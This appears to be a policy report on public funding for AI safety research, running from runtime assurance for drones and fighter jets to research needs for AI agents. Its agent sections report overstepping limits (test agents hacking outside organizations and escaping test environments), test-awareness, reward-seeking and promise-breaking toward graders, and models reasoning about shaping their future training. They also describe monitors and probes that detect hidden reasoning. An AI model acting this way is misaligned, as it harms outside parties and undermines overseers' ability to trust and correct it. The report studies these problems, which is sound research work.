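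They also assumed that there was no wind, that nothing in the city moved, and that the drone knew where every obstacle was. A delivery drone could not rely on any of these assumptions. DARPA and NSF paid for part of the research, along with Toyota and other industrial sponsors. A later version, *SOTER on ROS* (2020), makes much of the software reusable on other robots.

An Air Force grant supported a test on a much larger machine. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights of a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The system tested, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it immediately began a preset escape maneuver. As that path gets closer to a limit, Guardrails gradually blends the maneuver into the pilot's commands.

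The researchers told the pilot to try to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above 22,700 feet and then below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two. Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests over five flights. The force on the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the system limited the command, which the aircraft briefly overshot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

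A human pilot flew the aircraft in every test, so the flights do not show how Guardrails would handle a learned controller, which might fail in stranger ways than a pilot would. The mathematical guarantee is also limited to a simplified model of the aircraft. Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology.

Runtime assurance is harder to apply on a road than in the air. A drone can hover and an aircraft can fly level, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. The monitor also needs accurate data on where obstacles are. If the car's vision network does not detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on it will calculate that the road is clear.

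### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A vision network usually gives an answer for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The network may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so researchers try to detect such images separately.

One common method uses the network's internal values. For each image, the network produces a list of numbers that describe what it has detected, so similar scenes have similar lists. The detector measures how far a new image's list is from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the car slows down, stops or signals for help.

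Engineers can set the threshold using familiar images that they kept out of training. If they choose the distance that only 0.1% of those images exceed, they know roughly how many false alarms to expect. But a car that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds, far too often to stop each time. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but the car would then react later to something unfamiliar.

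The threshold also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar scenes. To measure that share, researchers need examples of unfamiliar scenes, and their examples may differ from the scenes a car eventually encounters. A dangerous scene can also look familiar, such as an ordinary road with black ice.

Under an NSF grant, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison planned to design learning methods that detect unusual data after deployment. In the DARPA program that also funded HRL Laboratories, researchers worked with Boeing to test a detector on a small test aircraft. The detector recognized when something had obscured or distorted the camera's view, and the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. The detector also found an obstacle during taxiing, and the aircraft steered around it. DARPA's account does not say how many obstacles the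 detector missed or how many false alarms it raised, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy program to make learning-enabled vehicles more predictable. The program's official description, *Assured Autonomy*, sets the goal of "continual assurance". Engineers would make a provisional safety case during design, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings changed. Traditional safety standards, by contrast, assume that a system stops changing once it is in use.

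The first phase lasted 18 months and combined several of the methods described above. For the aircraft, a team at Berkeley developed VerifAI, a set of tools for analyzing learned systems under uncertain conditions. HRL Laboratories used mathematical models to find situations in which the Army vehicle's software might fail, then confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behavior. The vehicle also carried a monitor that measured how far its behavior departed from the model.

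Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle. It inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map of the area, and used much less time and energy than before. That is partly a gain in capability, so not all of the program's budget counts as safety research.

After these trials, the program's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that "important work" remained before the technologies would be ready for real use. The next phase was to cover more hazards and adapt the methods to changing environments. DARPA planned to publish the tools for commercial and military users. One participant, the research institute SRI, lists $2.02 million in funding for its project, *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*.

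### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

NSF planned to spend $20 million on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

NSF was unusually specific about the evidence it wanted. Every proposal had to:

- define safety for the whole system in plain English, in a way that researchers could test or prove
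- list the conditions under which the system would be safe
- provide a method for measuring how far the system met the definition
- check that method through rigorous simulation, prototypes and trials on actual systems.

NSF would return a proposal for a larger project without review if its plan did not include experiments on a real learning-enabled system. NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate at its ordinary task, which was a sensible way to keep capability research out of a safety budget.

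Protection against deliberate attacks was also excluded, although a deployed car may face them. NSF funds some of that work elsewhere, including a project that began in July 2025 on malicious inputs to connected autonomous vehicles.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or just under $1 million each. Besides the work at Virginia and Wisconsin, they included a Princeton project to monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when necessary. Researchers at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina planned a learning version of Simplex, the design that SOTER's switching is based on. A few projects dealt with text-generating AI. The announcement describes only the researchers' plans, so it doesn't show whether their methods worked.

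Open Philanthropy, one of the program's two private partners, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to cover a quarter of the program's planned funding. Counting the whole program as federal spending would therefore overstate what taxpayers contributed.

NSF took the last proposals for the now-archived program in January 2024. Existing grants could continue, but researchers with new ideas must now apply to broader programs. NSF's program for networked physical systems still supports some of this work. Projects that began in August 2025 include one on reducing errors in air traffic control and one on controllers that stay safe when a computer has to cut a calculation short. The second addresses a problem similar to the one that crashed the SOTER drone.

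### What has reached machines in regular use

The best example of runtime assurance in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It activates only after a pilot would normally have reacted, so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying. However, Auto GCAS is a check on a human pilot, and it contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

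The same paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced aircraft controllers, until researchers can prove more about neural networks. With this approach, a regulator could concentrate on the monitor and the safe controller, which are much easier to check than the learned one. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, already contains recommendations for runtime assurance.

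Plans for flying with a neural network have been cautious. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out safety requirements for a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a network would steer one aircraft back into formation with another. A runtime assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area. The plan also called for simulating every scenario before the flight and having a human safety pilot ready to take over at any moment.

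The learned systems in the other projects were at an earlier stage than Auto GCAS. The ACAS Xu networks were prototypes, Desai and colleagues flew small research drones, and DARPA's teams used test vehicles. None of these trials involved a commercial self-driving taxi or delivery drone, so they do not show whether the companies that run these services use the methods that federal money helped develop.

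## What research do AI agents need before they can be trusted to act alone?

Before a company can trust AI agents to work without supervision, it needs research on whether an agent's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use, what training has taught the agent to pursue, what is happening inside the model, and what many agents do when they work together. Some methods for testing cars and drones still help, but they aren't enough. An engineer testing a delivery drone can list the commands it may send to its motors, define a crash, and expect the drone to fly the same way over a town as on a test range. With an AI agent, it is harder to list the possible actions, define a failure, and expect the same behaviour outside the test.

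### Why the methods for vehicles transfer only in part

The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified took in five numbers and chose among five instructions. An agent that pays a company's invoices takes in whatever text anyone emails the company, and it can respond with any message or command its tools accept. A few ranges of numbers can't describe all those inputs, so a mathematical proof that covers them is a long way off.

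Runtime assurance transfers better, at least for harm that can be measured with a number. The company could route the agent's payments through a simple program that holds any payment over $1,000 until a person approves it. Like the drone's monitor in SOTER, this program works no matter how the agent makes its decisions. But SOTER's monitor could wait until the last moment to step in because a drone can fly only so far between two checks. An agent with access to a database has no similar limit on how much it can change between checks, since one command may change a single record or every record.

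Harm is also hard to define in advance. A collision is easy to define, but a $900 payment may be harmless or disastrous depending on whether the supplier delivered the goods and whether the bank account belongs to the supplier. A rule that blocked every slightly unusual payment would stop the agent from doing its job, and a list of forbidden actions would omit any that nobody had thought of.

The third difference is that a language model could detect a test and behave more carefully during it, which a car cannot do. The text of the test can contain clues, such as a company with no history or a task that leads too conveniently to a temptation.

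### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 real jobs, but recognizes nine out of ten tests as tests and makes no such errors in those. Its error rate in tests is then only one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 test runs without an error should support a rate below one in 1,000, because an agent with exactly that rate would complete them all without an error only 5% of the time. This agent would do so 74% of the time. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of its error rate in tests, which is a tenth of its rate in real jobs.

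In the summer of 2026, several models under test took real-world actions that their testers had neither requested nor expected. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations.

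The models had been doing security exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had actually connected them to the internet. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the cybersecurity safeguards that its released models have, which is normal for such tests.

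The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents occurred in six of them, according to the technology news site TechSpot. That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester who ran 1,000 of these exercises would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one such run. The rate among agents that could reach the internet may have been much higher, because a run without a connection could not have produced an incident of this kind.

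On July 28, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the AI agents it was testing internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what malicious users could do with them. The agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

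In the Anthropic incidents, the models may have treated real systems as part of a game, and they might have behaved better if they had recognized that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, and it brought in METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently.

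AISI's follow-up makes the innocent explanation less convincing, at least for Mythos 5. In October, AISI described replaying its scenario. The only change was telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. A questionnaire about ethics would therefore have been a poor way to predict the model's behavior.

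Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may only be better at recognizing tests, and researchers can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

The incidents show that an error in a test's setup can harm people outside the test, so testing an AI agent can itself count as deployment. Because the testers had removed safeguards, the incidents are not a measure of how often released products would behave this way.

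A good answer to this problem would give companies a factor for converting an agent's error rate in tests into its error rate in real use. Researchers might replay real jobs inside a copy of a company's systems and find, say, that serious errors are three times as common in real use as in the test. A company whose agent makes one serious error in 10,000 test runs would then plan for three in 10,000 real jobs. If each error cost $20,000, errors would cost an average of $6 a job. The company could let the agent work alone on jobs where it saves more than $6, and keep a person in charge of the rest.

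### What training rewards teach a model to pursue

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the agent's work and the scores serve as rewards. The agent may learn to do what the user wants or to do whatever scores well. Nobody can tell which by watching the agent while the grader rewards what the user wants, but the difference appears when the grader is wrong or absent. If the grader only checked that every invoice was marked "paid", an agent might learn to mark invoices without sending any money.

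Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organization that studies and tests AI models. They refer to a model's "beliefs", which here can simply mean information that affects its output. Their method has four steps:

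1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turns the description into thousands of articles, memos and transcripts, about 4,600 for each authority.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
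4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare their choices.

If f is one of the two choices, the result is

gap = R(grader prefers f) − R(grader prefers the opposite)

where R is the share of attempts in which the model chooses f. The other authority always disagrees with the grader, so a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents in the test described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and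 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The researchers added the second authority because changing only one preference at a time had given ambiguous results in early trials. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership also changed its coding style after reading about a fictional European law. Its written reasoning showed that it had inferred the leadership would want it to follow the law. Setting two authorities against each other removes this ambiguity.

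The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions with far less effort, but a model may interpret such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users preferred, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that model rather than the method. Their explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for them.

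They also measured harmless habits, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks in its code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its choices between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets, but results were mixed in the other two. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that customers used.

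A simple calculation shows how training could have this effect. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If each round of training changes how common each kind of attempt is in proportion to its success rate, the odds of reasoning about the grader rise by half each round. The share rises from 10% to 14%, then to 20%, and reaches about 86% after ten rounds. Nobody intended this increase, and the developer sees only that scores are improving.

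Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that spreading a fixed amount of training over more varied tasks will favor strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards. As the number of kinds of task grows, agents get less practice at a trick that works in only one kind, but they can practice a general strategy in all of them. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model. This would be a problem for developers, because varied training is also a common way to make agents more useful.

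In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment during a training course and did not find the effect. The experiment used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of training. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, but one failed replication cannot show which, if either, is the reason.

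Training a model to cheat does seem to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose learned values anyone can download), before and after other researchers had trained it to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points on one coding habit. The same kind of training raised the gap from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model.

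If this measurement were reliable, a developer could check a model several times during training and change the tasks or the grader when the gap began to widen. A company could ask for the result before it stopped having people check an agent's payments. An agent that is honest only because it has learned that graders reward honesty might have no reason to stay honest without those checks.

Training the tendency away may be difficult. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect its later training. A model that did this could behave well during training to avoid being changed by it. In the paper's examples, the goals GLM-5.3 was protecting appeared to match what its developers wanted.

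### Reading a model's internal workings

Developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but Højmark and colleagues found that it doesn't always show when a model is acting with the grader in mind. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Even if every transcript with reasoning about the grader also contained such an action, at least 7 in 100 transcripts contained the action without that reasoning.

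An alternative is to examine the numbers that the model computes as it works. Researchers collect these internal values from examples in which they know that something is present, such as text about a grader, and from others in which it is absent. They then fit a formula called a linear probe, which multiplies each internal value a by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

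If a probe's score is above some threshold, what it was built to detect is probably present. Researchers can also shift the model's internal values in the direction the probe found and see whether the model acts differently. If it does, those values affect the model's behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

Højmark and colleagues cite two results of this kind from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of internal values found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader that neither the instructions nor the model's own text mentioned. For Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were hard to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell.

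The second result is stronger evidence because it came from an intervention. The 5% figure depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it raised them in 2% of episodes and caught 80% of real cases, the true rate would be just under 4%. If it raised them in 5% of episodes, the true rate could be zero. The monitor's readings are difficult to check because, in the cases of most interest, the model wrote nothing that would confirm them.

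Even an imperfect probe could save a company a great deal of checking. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs a day and ten of them are dangerous. A probe that catches 90% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 109 jobs, nine of them dangerous. Employees could review those 109 instead of all 10,000, and one dangerous job a day would go unreviewed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. It might be fine for an agent that handles invoices of a few hundred dollars and unacceptable for one that controls a hospital's drug orders.

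### What many agents do together

A company might divide the work of paying invoices among several agents. One reads the emails, another looks up the suppliers and another sends the payments. Each could do its task correctly while none checks why a supplier's bank account changed last week.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had records from 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal.

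The instructions required a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $1,445 per patient even if the program makes no mistakes. Staying within $1,000 means treating at most 14, so at least half the patients with sepsis would go untreated. The agents had to choose between the goals. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times and measured how the choice differed between single agents and teams.

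With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams of agents had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. Among 28 patients with sepsis, that difference amounts to 16 or 17 more deaths. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Better models don't always make worse teams. In another task, the agents had to build a news recommender that would attract many readers without recommending misinformation. The team of Mythos Preview agents did only 3 points worse than a single agent, while teams of the other four models did 12 to 17 points worse. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's abilities, or from how the team did on a different task.

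The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. Each programmer agent worked on its own part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice that patients would be harmed, or fix the problem if they noticed it.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, averaged over the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. By this estimate, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. However, another Claude model recorded the behaviours from the transcripts, with access to each run's outcome. That could have influenced its answers, even though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task,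 the same behaviours helped explain the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

The researchers then tried to close the gap in several ways:

- A group chat for all nine agents helped somewhat with the two most capable models in the sepsis task, but not reliably.
- Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
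- Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, usually helped.
- Having the manager write a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work helped a little.
- Combining the safety lead with the document worked best, although in the news task it left teams of Opus 4.6 agents 8 points below a single agent.

The document seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program or noticed harm. A higher safety score is not always a better result, because a program that treated all 100 patients would score perfectly on safety but cost four times the target. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their standard, which is reasonable only if that agent balanced deaths against money well.

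Agents also wrote consulting proposals, some for harmless work such as waste management and some for clients who wanted help evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams again produced less ethical proposals than a single agent. With an independent ethics lead, the teams' proposals were more ethical than the single agent's.

A company could use these results now, at little cost, by giving one agent responsibility for the whole job and the authority to stop it. It should also test the full team, since it can learn little about nine agents by testing one. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, with support from an Anthropic fellowship program, and all the agents in a team shared the same goal. Agents that belong to different companies and bargain with one another may fail in other ways.

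### Which problems need access to frontier models

Universities can do much of this research without help from the companies that build the most advanced, or frontier, models. They can download open-weight models, train them further and examine their internal computations. They can also pay to use closed models, but they see only the output.

| Problem | What a university can study alone | What needs a developer's help |
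|---|---|---|
| Whether tests predict use | How models recognize tests, and how to make tests more realistic | Comparing tests with records of real use |
| What training teaches | Training experiments on open-weight models | Versions saved during a frontier model's training |
| Internal workings | Probes and interventions on open-weight models | The internal values of closed models |
| Teams of agents | Teams that run on open-weight or paid models | Records of large teams at work in companies |

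Research on what training teaches depends most on access to saved versions of models. Højmark and colleagues trained 144 variants of o3, 36 from each of four saved versions, just for their experiments on coding style. No outsider could have done this, because OpenAI had not released the saved versions. The replication on Olmo 3 shows that a single researcher can run a similar experiment if a developer publishes its saved versions. Publishing them may still not be enough, because the replication also shows that a tendency can appear in one company's training but not in another's.

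Research on teams of agents needs the least help. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their agents ordinary tools and instructions, and published the software that coordinates the agents. At first, the software worked directly only with Anthropic's tools, but other researchers can extend it.

### What federal bodies do

CAISI is the federal body closest to these problems, but the rapid tests it has proposed for 2027 would measure what models can do. In the summer's incidents, agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and a test of ability does not show how likely an agent is to do that. CAISI would need a different kind of test to measure that likelihood, and it would have to keep models from recognizing that they were being tested.

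The federal research programs with the most developed methods, DARPA's Assured Autonomy and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, were mainly about physical machines.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes making the measurement of agents' behaviour a federal research priority, including how agents learn over time, respond to vague goals and interact in groups. It suggests that DARPA's Information Innovation Office design secure ways for agents to communicate, and that NSF use its existing fast grants for more basic questions. The memo argues that companies may not address failures that arise among many agents, because it is unclear who would be liable.

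Kraprayoon says agencies could begin by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. Based on the $2.36 billion that agencies reported for AI in 2025, this would be $118 million to $236 million a year, though only part of it would go to research on agents.

Kraprayoon also proposed a consortium, led by DARPA and NSF, in which companies would give researchers access to their models and some computing time. In return, the companies would get help with their own safety problems and keep the commercial rights to the results. This could let university researchers study the internal values of closed models. It would help less with research on training unless the agreement also covered versions of the models saved during training, which companies may be more reluctant to share than a finished model.

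## Which problems should public money go to first?

Federal agencies could spend safety money on methods for judging self-driving cars, monitors for AI agents, stronger protection for the computers that hold AI models, or dozens of other areas. The most detailed attempt to rank them is a 2025 survey of experts. The White House and several think tanks have also published lists, and most favor better ways to test AI models. Hardly any of the lists include the safety of cars, drones and robots. A good ranking also has to account for what companies would fund on their own, which the survey did not cover.

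### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so, or about one in ten. Each person picked the broad categories they knew best and rated the areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on two statements:

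- Importance: solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. These five areas scored highest, with the number of raters in brackets.

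| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing models for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of their situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
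| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, giving it an average of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Its promise score, the product of the two averages, is 19.70. O'Brien and colleagues also published how much the ratings varied, and only one set of answers fits those figures. On importance, seven people answered 5, one answered 4 and one answered 3. On tractability, three answered 5, five answered 4 and one answered 3. For each statement, then, eight people agreed and one was neutral.

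Experts preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. Three areas of mathematical theory about how neural networks learn ranked last. All six areas on how agents interact with one another ranked in the top 18.

Some respondents had doubts about the highest-ranked areas. One worried that learning to predict new abilities would also help companies build more capable models, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Respondents also warned that monitoring of agents overlaps with ordinary surveillance and said the government should not run it directly. A federal program could respond by paying for monitoring tools that companies operate themselves.

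### How much the rankings can support

Only three people rated the area in first place, and all three gave it 5 for importance. If one of them had answered 3 instead, its promise score would have been 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, and the same change by one of them would have moved that area only from fourth to fifth.

Three people can easily produce a perfect score by chance. If half of all specialists in an area would answer 5 and the other half 4, three picked at random would all answer 5 one time in eight. Nine would do so one time in 512.

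Different people also rated different areas, so a higher score may only mean that an area's specialists are more enthusiastic. The researchers invited people who had been lead authors on important papers in each area, and many respondents probably rated their own field. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check this. About half of those who described their jobs worked at universities, and only one worked mainly for a government.

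Finding dangerous abilities that a model hides or that nobody has thought to measure ranked sixth, but its high score is the best supported. Sixteen people rated this area, with averages of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, and they disagreed less than the raters of any other area.

The survey has no usable result for cars, drones and robots. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that received fewer than three ratings on either question, including robot safety, the protection of vision systems against malicious inputs, the use of AI to do AI research, and every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. These areas lack scores because few specialists in them answered, not because experts consider them unimportant.

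Two kinds of method that engineers use on physical machines ranked low in the survey. Mathematical proof that an AI system meets its specification came 54th out of 76, and control theory, which covers controllers like the one that can take over from a drone's learned software, came 72nd. But the survey was mainly about language models and large disasters. A respondent might have given a low rating to a method that would prevent hundreds of road deaths a year, because each crash kills only one or two people.

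### Important problems that $10 million would not solve

Eight areas scored at least 4 on importance but much lower on tractability. Six of them are about security:

- controlling who and what can reach a model's weights, the learned values that make it work (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability)
- checking that nobody has tampered with the chips and software a model depends on (4.57 and 3.00)
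- stopping a model from copying itself to other computers (4.00 and 2.75)
- encrypting weights and protecting the keys (4.50 and 3.25)
- running models in sealed-off hardware that even the computer's owner can't inspect (4.57 and 3.43)
- detecting models or training data that someone has secretly altered (4.00 and 3.00).

The other two are about understanding models. One is working out how language models reason (5.00 and 3.50), and the other is finding out what a model has learned that does not show in its output (4.25 and 3.25). The survey's table includes a ninth area, a method for using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones, but the gap between its scores is smaller.

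Research on security and research on how models reason are expensive for different reasons. A security method has to work with chips, operating systems and data centers that different companies build, and a thief needs only one weak point. Understanding how models reason may take many years of basic research, and nobody knows which approach will succeed.

A low tractability score means only that an expert expected little progress from $10 million over two years. Suppose a way of protecting model weights would cost $200 million and prevent $2 billion of harm, but the first $10 million would achieve almost nothing. An expert might give it a 1 even though it would be well worth funding. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programs lasting two to five years for AI security, but they did not ask how much progress $100 million or $200 million would buy, so the survey can't show how large these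 programs should be.

The distinction between affordable and expensive areas is also imprecise. The researchers say that their 15 most promising areas all scored at least 4 on both questions, but two of them scored below 4 on tractability. One of those two, how language models reason, is therefore listed both among the best opportunities and among the problems too large for the available funding.

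### What the White House has asked agencies to fund

Each year the White House tells agencies which research to favor in their budget requests. In its September 2025 memo for fiscal 2027, it asked for research on how AI models arrive at their outputs (interpretability), how to control them, how to make them robust against attack, and how to evaluate them better. It also listed self-driving cars, drones and robots as uses of AI to develop, but did not separately mention their safety.

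In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, signed the memo for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). It lists none of those four topics as a priority and centers AI funding on the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The day after the signing, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

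The 2028 memo does call for general-purpose robots capable of "reliable operation in real-world environments". Some of the research needed for that, such as work on helping a robot notice a failed sensor, would improve safety. But a warehouse robot can reliably move every box on time and still hit a worker who steps into its path. Kratsios and Vought also encourage basic research on uncertainty and on the control of complex systems, which could lead to better safety methods for drones and cars, although they do not mention that use.

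The administration may still be interested in AI safety research despite the change between the two memos. In August 2026, a month after the second memo, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) listed 12 subfields of AI and autonomy that matter for national security. They include interpretability and control, robustness against attack, and ways to identify AI agents and confirm who they are acting for. The strategy is meant to be consistent with the July memo. However, most of the subfields are about capability, such as planning and autonomous military command, and the list has no budget. A more detailed plan for AI is supposed to follow, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026).

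### The AI Action Plan and the missing research plan

The administration's most specific commitments to this research are in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policies, contains these recommendations:

- DARPA should lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from CAISI and NSF.
- NIST, NSF, the Department of Energy and other science agencies should support research on measuring and evaluating AI.
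- NSF and the Department of Energy should pay for places to try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings, including transportation.
- Agencies and universities should hold an event where academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

The plan justifies the DARPA program mainly by military need. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model risky to use when lives depend on the result. A method that solved this problem for the military would probably help hospitals and car companies too, if DARPA published it.

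The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked progress on all 103 recommendations in the plan as of August 27, 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and could not confirm the status of the other 33 from public information. CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models, and NSF had funded test sites for transportation, farming and disaster response. The review doesn't mention the DARPA program, but this is only weak evidence of delay because the public record was incomplete for about a third of the recommendations.

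The Action Plan also promised a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which would set federal priorities for the next three to five years. The government asked for suggestions in April 2025 and published 332 responses that June, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. A year later, the latest plan on NITRD's list of AI research documents was still the Biden administration's 2023 update. Without a new plan, agencies have to work from an action plan, a national security list and two annual memos with different priorities.

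### What three think tanks recommend

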